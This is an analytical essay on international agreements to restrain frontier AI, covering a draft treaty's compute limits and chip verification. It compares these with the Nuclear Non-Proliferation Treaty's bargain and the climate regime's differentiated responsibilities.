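# Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Climate Equity as Models for Agreements to Restrain AI

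## What an agreement to restrain AI would ask of states

An international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to stop or limit work on the most powerful AI systems, and to let outsiders check that they had done so. No such agreement exists. Proponents argue that a sufficiently capable system could do harm far beyond the country that built it, so restraint by one or a few governments would not protect anyone for long. Most states, though, have never built an advanced AI system. They would be giving up the option to build one, and will want to know what they would get in return.

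Governments have made agreements of this kind before, on very different terms. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Under the climate agreements that grew out of a 1992 United Nations convention, countries that have emitted more and can pay more take on heavier duties. Either can serve as a template, an existing regime used as a model for designing or justifying a new one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at both and described AI as a mixture, because it carries a risk of human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and limits on it may mean forgoing short-term economic gains, as environmental rules do.

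### The parts of a restraint bargain

A restraint bargain is an agreement in which states accept limits on a technology in exchange for benefits, reciprocal limits or payment. It settles who must refrain, from what, what they receive, and who checks that they comply. Without checking, the other terms are worth little. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China as a game, finds that each country still has an incentive to advance in secret even when the pause leaves both better off.

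Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the field advances, so a rule about "frontier" models needs a fixed measure.

The usual candidate is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply it, and developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In training, a developer adjusts a model's many billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. This takes far more hardware than inference, which is running the finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a few.

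A model has open weights when its developer has published the learned parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall them once they are published.

### Three properties of advanced AI

Whether the nuclear or the climate template fits better depends largely on three properties of the technology.

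Advanced AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. In May 2026 the American developer Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos from the public on safety grounds. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), Mythos belonged to a new class of models that find security flaws in software with extraordinary speed and precision. Defenders need this skill to repair systems, as do attackers to break into them.

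A few firms in a few countries also control the production of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the bottlenecks: the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This concentration makes control feasible, and it also lets the countries that host these firms decide who else gets AI hardware.

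The last property is catastrophic potential. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how probable a catastrophe is, but it does show that the fear is no longer confined to the industry's critics.

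### A draft treaty from November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field, but the draft's legal definition is an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Unauthorised development above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so innocent intent would not be a defence.

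They base their case for a halt more on the size of the stakes than on certainty. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, far more than any regulator of nuclear plants would tolerate. They think a halt might have to last decades.

**Who must refrain.** Every state would eventually have to refrain. The drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement. So the United States and China would lead a coalition and draw in nearly all other states. Power in the coalition would be very unequal. Its Executive Council would at first have only the United States and China as members. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the coalition's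 technical body. The Council could add members or invite other states to its deliberations. Amendments to the agreement would take effect once Council members agreed, and other parties could only recommend them.

**From what.** The limits fall on training, and the drafters set them in computing operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
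| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possible exemptions |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what leading developers already use to train their models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weights model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

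A cap on operations can't be enforced unless inspectors know where the chips are, so within 120 days each state would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The threshold is sixteen because a large run on so few chips would be slow enough to discourage cheating. On the drafters' assumptions, one H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so sixteen deliver 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would take a little over a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, but about two years to complete one of 10²⁴. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their final site.

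The draft would restrict research as well as chips. The drafters call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them because better methods get more out of the same hardware. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the historical trend they cite, it will have fallen a hundredfold early in the fifth year. The hidden cluster that needed two years would then need about a week. Barnett, who is also one of the drafters, cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, at which the hundredfold drop would take little more than a year. States would therefore ban or supervise work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

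Every party to the agreement would receive protection from catastrophe. Parties could also keep using existing AI and buy chips with a presumption of approval, whereas outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between parties, would need the Council's consensus, because a state might build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

As a last resort, members could also sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in any country, whether or not it had joined, on credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. A state that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The "bargain" is less voluntary than the word suggests, because a country that never joined could still be attacked.

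The coalition's technical body would coordinate inspections, while the United States and China would each run its own verification and receive everything the body learns. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of verifier affects both an agreement's political prospects and its security risks. A middle-sized country could reasonably worry that the draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview its scientists.

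It is also unclear whether inspectors would find everything. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100s and upwards but may miss smaller ones. The draft sets its threshold at sixteen. To find clusters between those sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and domestic police. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner. The drafters concede that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

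These choices about power and money can change without changing the technical limits. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same training thresholds as the two-power draft, to which it is related, but a fifteen-seat council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and all parties would elect the other ten. Every party would pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's, so a state that wants a vote may have to help pay for the inspectors. Under the two-power draft, the Council's own members would cover the regular budget.

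Current policy is far from either text. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and left the companies to police themselves. A treaty would instead bind governments, cap what their companies may train and admit foreign inspectors.

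### The right to build and the use of AI

The training limits are the same for every party but would affect them very differently. Companies in the United States and China have already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP and could keep running and selling them. A country that has trained no frontier model would give up the option to train one during the halt, and would still have none of its own when the halt ended, possibly decades later.

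One can argue that the option to train frontier AI is worth little to most states. Few have the chips, money or specialists to do it, so the rest would lose nothing tangible by renouncing it. But the leading states would have to stop live projects. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. On this view, the leading states sacrifice the most, and everyone else gains protection while giving up little.

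This argument assumes that today's costs are fixed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year, a mid-sized economy may soon be able to afford a training run that only a giant company can afford now. A halt would then stop latecomers just as they were gaining the means to start, and would preserve the existing ranking of states. Whether the burden looks fair depends on whether one measures it by what each state stops doing or by where each state ends up. The second measure seems better for an agreement meant to last decades, since governments will have to defend the agreement at home long after the cancelled projects are forgotten.

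It also matters a great deal whether a country loses the right to build AI or the use of it. A country that loses the right to build can no longer train its own general-purpose model, while one that loses the use of AI cannot run anyone's, so its hospitals, schools and firms go without. The draft takes the right to build from all parties. The countries at risk of losing the use of AI are mainly those that stay out. The drafters suggest that the coalition, besides denying these countries chips, could also bar them from renting computing power or reaching AI models over the internet.

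Parties could safely keep using existing models only while those models were not themselves dangerous. The drafters judged that they met this condition in August 2025. Barnett still assumed so a year later, but warned that companies were racing to automate AI research, and a model that could do such research would need controls on its use as well. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

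Permission to use AI also does not guarantee access to it. No article obliges a company to serve customers in other countries, and under the article on model testing, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. Any country can keep running a model with published weights and adapt it within the limit on further training, but for anything better it would depend on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's export policy.

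Equity claims arise here. These are claims that fairness entitles a state to access, payment, a lighter burden or a say. The draft offers little to meet them. Its preamble is modelled on that of the NPT, whose parties affirm that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties". In the AI version, the parties are only "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, which does much less for a country that has little access.

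## The nuclear bargain: renunciation in exchange for technology and disarmament

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other governments wanted something in return, and they got promises of technology and disarmament that were worded much more loosely than their own obligations.

### How the superpowers came to offer terms

Civilian nuclear aid had helped create the problem. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries, partly to win influence. A reactor that runs on uranium also makes plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate for use in bombs. According to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, analysts expected that by 1985 the world's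 reactors would make enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day.

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In a history of non-proliferation for the magazine Asterisk, the nuclear-security grantmaker Carl Robichaud cites research that traces the warning to a secret study by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, and that many others could follow because its cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

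For three years the main obstacle to a treaty was a plan for NATO allies to share a nuclear force, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb. Private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a tentative agreement in late 1966, and the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967. By the end of May 1968 the treaty was in its seventh draft, largely because states without nuclear weapons kept asking for changes.

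These states wanted the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals in return. They also feared that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries, since the nuclear powers would face none. They demanded protection against nuclear attack as well, but the treaty did not provide it. Instead, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored a UN Security Council resolution and declared that they would seek immediate help from the Council, where each of them has a veto, for any party under nuclear threat.

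### The articles

The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970 and now has 191 parties. The text, which the UN's disarmament office reproduces in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles. The bargain rests mainly on these seven:

| Article | Whom it binds | Content | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | No transfer of nuclear weapons, no help in acquiring them | No inspectorate |
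| II | All other parties | No receiving, making or acquiring nuclear weapons | International inspectors, under Article III |
| III | All other parties, and all exporters | Inspections of all peaceful nuclear material; exports only under inspection | International inspectors |
| IV | All parties | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share it | Nobody |
| VI | All parties | Negotiations in good faith on disarmament | Nobody |
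| IX | All parties | Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | A matter of record |
| X | All parties | Withdrawal on three months' notice; a decision on extension after 25 years | The withdrawing state judges its own reasons |

The bans in Articles I and II cover every nuclear explosive, so a party cannot avoid them by saying its device is for mining. But a nuclear-weapon state may keep its own bombs on an ally's soil. American negotiators gave their allies this interpretation, and the Soviet Union saw it and did not challenge it. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are 100 to 120 American bombs in Europe.

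The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections in Article III, called safeguards, using accounting and site visits to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept safeguards. To soften this difference in obligations, the United States offered in December 1967 to open its own nuclear plants to inspection, except those with "direct national security significance". The other four nuclear-weapon states made their own safeguards agreements between 1976 and 1988.

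Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for parties that comply with Articles I and II. It also requires parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those in a position to help must do so, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. Nobody has defined how much exchange this requires, and no tribunal rules on whether a country has supplied enough.

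The drafters were much more exact in Article V, which covers nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Nuclear-weapon states would charge as little as possible for this service and nothing for research and development. The service never became available, and a 1996 treaty against nuclear tests would outlaw such explosions if it entered into force. The one benefit with a pricing rule therefore turned out to be worthless, and any agreement that fixes its rewards while a technology is young runs the same risk.

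Article VI requires each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no target or deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion, that states must also conclude such negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, later sued Britain for failing to disarm, but in 2016 the court found that it had no jurisdiction.

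### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors verify only the renunciation, not the promises of technology and disarmament. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that this work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly check what a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and the world learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had accepted it by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

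For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and the European Union cited the same number in June 2026. For another 61 states that had accepted the protocol, the IAEA reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. Evaluations take years and many of these countries have little nuclear material, so the lack of a full conclusion is not an accusation. Still, more than half a century after the treaty took effect, inspectors give full assurance for fewer than half of its parties.

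### How far the weapons spread

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, compared with the 15 to 25 Kennedy warned there might be. Five of them qualified as nuclear-weapon states under Article IX of the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six weapons while outside the treaty, then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia later invaded Ukraine, despite having promised to respect its borders.

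This is a very good record compared with what officials feared in the 1960s, but that is a soft standard. Kennedy was warning of what might happen, and the fact that it didn't happen does little to show which policy prevented it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, used nearly the same number in 2025 when he asked listeners to imagine 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025).

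### Technology and the control of exports

The technology promise is harder to measure because most nuclear equipment is sold commercially. The clearest measure of aid is the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, which relies on pledges from members and had a target of €96 million for 2024. The IAEA reports that 111 of its 177 members paid their full share and 50 paid nothing.

The target comes to about half a million euros for each of the treaty's 186 non-nuclear-weapon states. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a campaigners' estimate that the nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, over a thousand times the whole target. Small sums can still do a lot of good. One IAEA programme has supported cancer care in 40 countries, with new hospitals, radiotherapy machines and trained physicists. But this aid goes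 to IAEA members, including India and Pakistan, whether or not they have renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

Exporters have also narrowed the promise. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Supplier states drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would export only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set further guidelines. In 1992 the group decided that buyers other than nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities to receive major exports.

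Suppliers could defend the controls by citing Article III, which already forbade exports without safeguards. Many buyers saw the group as a cartel that decided in private how much of Article IV to honour. Both views seem fair, because the controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build but also moved decisions about access from a treaty with near-universal membership to a group of sellers.

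In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Its members could now sell India reactors and fuel for civilian plants under safeguards, while India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors. India did not have to join the NPT or give up any weapons. Supporters argued that some inspections were better than none and that India had not passed its technology on. The exception did not violate the treaty, but it lowered the value of membership, because states that had renounced the bomb to gain access to nuclear trade now saw a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty get that access too.

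### The dispute over enrichment

The hardest dispute over Article IV is about making nuclear fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and the same centrifuges can raise it to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need or to the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs.

The early steps also take the most work, because the plant must process so much unwanted material. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, enriching natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes roughly 60 per cent of the work needed to produce bomb-grade material. Reaching 60 per cent enrichment takes more than 95 per cent of that work. A state can therefore come very close to a weapon while all its material remains under safeguards and every stage is described as civilian.

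The NPT sets no limit on enrichment. Iran's mission in Vienna made this point in December 2026 when it rejected a ceiling of 3 per cent, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Its further claim that no other binding instrument sets such a ceiling is more contentious. The United States, Britain, France and Germany hold that the Security Council reimposed legally binding restrictions on Iran's programme in 2025, according to their statement in Iran Watch's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Iran disputes that those restrictions are valid.

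Before American strikes in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, had set a limit of 3.67 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stockpile, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten. Inspectors have been unable to verify what became of it. In November 2026, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reported that Iran had refused to let inspectors visit an enrichment plant or see its design.

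The right in Article IV covers only peaceful purposes, which nobody can confirm without inspections. Iran replies that the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, bombed facilities that were under safeguards. Each side can point to a real breach by the other, and the treaty provides no judge to decide which matters more. Iran still says it has not suspended its NPT commitments, though some Iranian hardliners talk openly of a bomb, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026).

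### Warheads since 1970

Arsenals kept growing for 16 years after the disarmament promise took effect. The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by early 2026, a drop of 83 per cent. Nuclear-weapon states can fairly cite this as progress, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. They add that the total still shrinks only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

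| State | Position under the NPT | Warheads, early 2026 | Trend in usable stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,042 | Falling slowly |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | Rising fast |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 370 | Stable, with an increase ordered |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | Rising or about to rise |
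| India | Never joined | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | Rising |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 | Rising |

The five states that promised to negotiate disarmament own 96 per cent of these warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles, which exclude retired weapons, grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year to about 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts this as the ninth annual increase in a row. These estimates come from overlapping teams and rest partly on guesswork about secret programmes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

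All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that China has recently loaded hundreds of missiles into silos and that the French president ordered more warheads in March 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

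The nuclear powers also disagree about who should act next. The United States wants talks that include China. China answers that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibility onto others. Article VI sets no schedule or order of steps, so each can claim good faith while it waits for the other.

### From the 1995 extension to the 2026 deadlock

The treaty's expiry date gave states without nuclear weapons their only real leverage. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a majority of the parties could have renewed it for a fixed period and demanded results before the next renewal. Instead, at a conference of more than 170 countries, they extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995.

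Politically, the extension was part of a package, although the State Department's history calls it unconditional. The package also included a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. In hindsight, this looks like a poor trade for the states that had hoped for disarmament, because they gave up a deadline they controlled and could not enforce the goals they received in return.

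Many states without nuclear weapons have since sought disarmament through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021. It bans possession for every party and has no separate class of nuclear-weapon states. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less legitimate over time.

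The parties to the NPT meet to review it, usually every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the final draft for adoption. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been removed.

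Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees this as a deadlock over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Goodman seems right about what blocked the document, but that refusal matters more for the bargain. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

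The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists points that were removed or weakened in the draft outcome document, including criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the parties would have adopted the document with these changes. The next review is in 2031.

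### Whether the bargain caused restraint

Nearly all the countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons still have none, but this does not show that the treaty held them back. Robichaud compares the young treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". A government that wanted a bomb could decline to sign. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out in the early years, and several of them had weapons programmes.

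The promise of disarmament is the least plausible explanation for why states renounced nuclear weapons. Arsenals grew until 1986, yet more states kept joining the treaty, and membership had already risen from 46 to 91 by 1975. If governments had abstained because they expected the great powers to disarm, some should have reconsidered as the arsenals grew.

Technology is also a doubtful cause, because the help that rewards a state for renouncing weapons brings it closer to building them. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian nuclear aid programmes had made the world less secure. Trade may still have helped indirectly, because a country with reactors and foreign suppliers has something to lose if inspectors catch it cheating.

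McNamara's list of eight likely nuclear states allows a rough test of the other explanations, and no single one fits every case. China, India, Israel and South Africa built weapons, while Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. Cost cannot explain the difference, because the four that abstained were rich and technically advanced, and Pakistan and North Korea later built weapons with far less money. Security guarantees explain more, since Australia, Japan and West Germany had them from the United States, while India, Israel and South Africa had nothing comparable. But Sweden abstained despite being neutral, and China was a Soviet ally when its programme began.

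South Korea's restraint came from the American security guarantee and the threat to remove it, rather than from signing the NPT. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and was still pursuing it when it ratified the treaty in 1975. It backed down after Washington threatened to withdraw its protection and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant for separating plutonium.

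Robichaud gives weight to guarantees, export controls, and sanctions or force, but suggests that a shared norm against the bomb may matter even more. The norm's effect is the hardest to test, because a government that abstains out of self-interest will also say it is acting on principle.

Cabinet records could help to separate these explanations by showing whether ministers dropped a weapons programme for other reasons before they decided to sign, or because neighbours had accepted inspections, in which case the treaty influenced the decision. SIPRI reports that American alliances are now fraying and that several European states, including Germany, want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain. This is what one would expect if American guarantees had been keeping allies committed to renunciation. States that never had a guarantee, such as Brazil or Indonesia, are a better test of the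 treaty. If they begin to reconsider renunciation as arsenals grow, the disarmament promise mattered more than the record so far suggests.

Security guarantees and pressure probably stopped most of the countries that were best able to build a bomb. The treaty contributed mainly through inspections, which let countries see that their neighbours were also abstaining. An agreement that copied only the treaty's promises would leave out much of what made the treaty work.

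### What renunciation earns

The equity claim holds even if the promises did not cause the restraint. States without nuclear weapons gave up a legal option and opened their facilities to inspectors on stated terms, and they are owed those terms even if they would have accepted less. At the close of the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear-weapon states neglected their own.

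It is less clear what the non-nuclear states may fairly do about a breach. In an ordinary contract, a party that does not receive what it was promised can stop performing. But a state that built a bomb in protest against Russian or American arsenals would mainly endanger its neighbours, most of which had kept their word. The nuclear-weapon states can therefore fall behind on their promises with little consequence, because the obvious penalty would mainly harm other states.

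The claim also has little to do with need. Germany and Chad have the same right to peaceful nuclear energy because both renounced the bomb. A poor country that refused to sign would have no such claim under the treaty, however badly it needed electricity or cancer treatment. The entitlement is also the same however much a state gave up, so Sweden, which could have built a weapon, receives no more than a small island that could not. Only the clause about developing areas takes poverty into account, and it lets donors decide how much to give. A country that cannot afford a reactor has a right to buy one, but beyond that it depends on a fund to which 50 members paid nothing in 2024.

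## The climate bargain: shared duties of unequal weight

The climate agreements take account of a state's poverty, while the NPT largely does not. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (differentiated responsibilities for short), all states share the duty to protect the climate, but some must do more than others.

### From two lists to self-set pledges

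The principle entered climate law with the 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC). Under Article 3.1, parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity", and developed countries "should take the lead". The preamble gives two reasons: developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and developing countries would need more energy to grow. The United States never accepted the first reason as a source of legal obligation. When the same principle appeared in the declaration of the 1992 Rio summit, American negotiators stated for the record that their country's leadership rested on its wealth and expertise, and that it accepted no liability.

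The convention sorted countries into lists. Annex I listed the industrialised countries, including Russia and its former allies, which were to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II listed only the richer of these, which also had to fund developing countries' efforts. The other countries had only general duties, such as reporting emissions and drawing up climate programmes.

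Under Article 4.7, which has no equivalent in the NPT, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their promises on money and technology. A poor country that receives no help can therefore do less about its emissions without leaving or breaking the treaty. But the extra warming would do most harm to other poor countries.

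In 1995 the parties decided that their next agreement would add no commitments for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 therefore set binding targets only for Annex I countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Annex I countries could also meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, which CORE Econ's *Climate justice* describes as a carbon market.

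Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also setting limits for developing ones in the same period. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The 36 countries that took part throughout the first period all complied, nine of them by buying credits. The collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990 accounted for much of the eastern members' emissions cuts. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, so the penalty for missing a target worked only on countries that were willing to stay.

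Talks on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol failed at Copenhagen in 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each party writes for itself. Each party must submit a new pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. The agreement keeps differentiated responsibilities but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which the United States and China had agreed on in a joint announcement a year earlier. China kept the principle, and the United States got wording under which a country's duties could grow as it became richer.

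| Agreement | Who limits emissions | Who sets the limit | Who must pay | If a country falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC, 1992 | Annex I countries, as a loose aim | The treaty | Annex II countries | No penalty |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Annex I countries | Negotiators | Annex II countries | Shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | All parties | Each party for itself | "Developed" countries, a term without a definition | A committee without power to punish |

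Paris covers nearly all countries but binds them more loosely than Kyoto bound a few. Its binding rules concern procedure, so a government must submit a pledge and report on it, but missing the pledge breaks no explicit rule. The legal scholar Patricia Galvao Ferreira points out in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that governments have never agreed which measures of equity count or how much weight each deserves. Governments must explain why their own pledges are fair, but there is no mechanism to review the explanations. A stocktake every five years compares the combined pledges with the temperature goal but does not identify which countries' pledges are too small.

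### Five grounds for unequal burdens

Governments could leave the measures of equity open because they had different reasons for wanting unequal burdens. Philosophers and negotiators usually appeal to one or more of these five:

| Ground | Reason | Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical responsibility | Those who caused the damage should repair it | Cumulative emissions | Early emitters did not know, and most are dead |
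| Benefit from past emissions | Those who gained from the damage should give up part of the gain | Wealth that came from fossil fuels | Nobody can separate that wealth from the rest |
| Ability to pay | Those who can carry the cost most easily should carry it | Income | A country that grew rich cleanly pays as much as one that grew rich on coal |
| Equal shares per person | Everyone has the same claim on the atmosphere | Emissions per head | People's needs differ |
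| Right to development | People in poverty may put escaping it first | Income below a threshold | Rich people in poor countries can shelter behind their neighbours |

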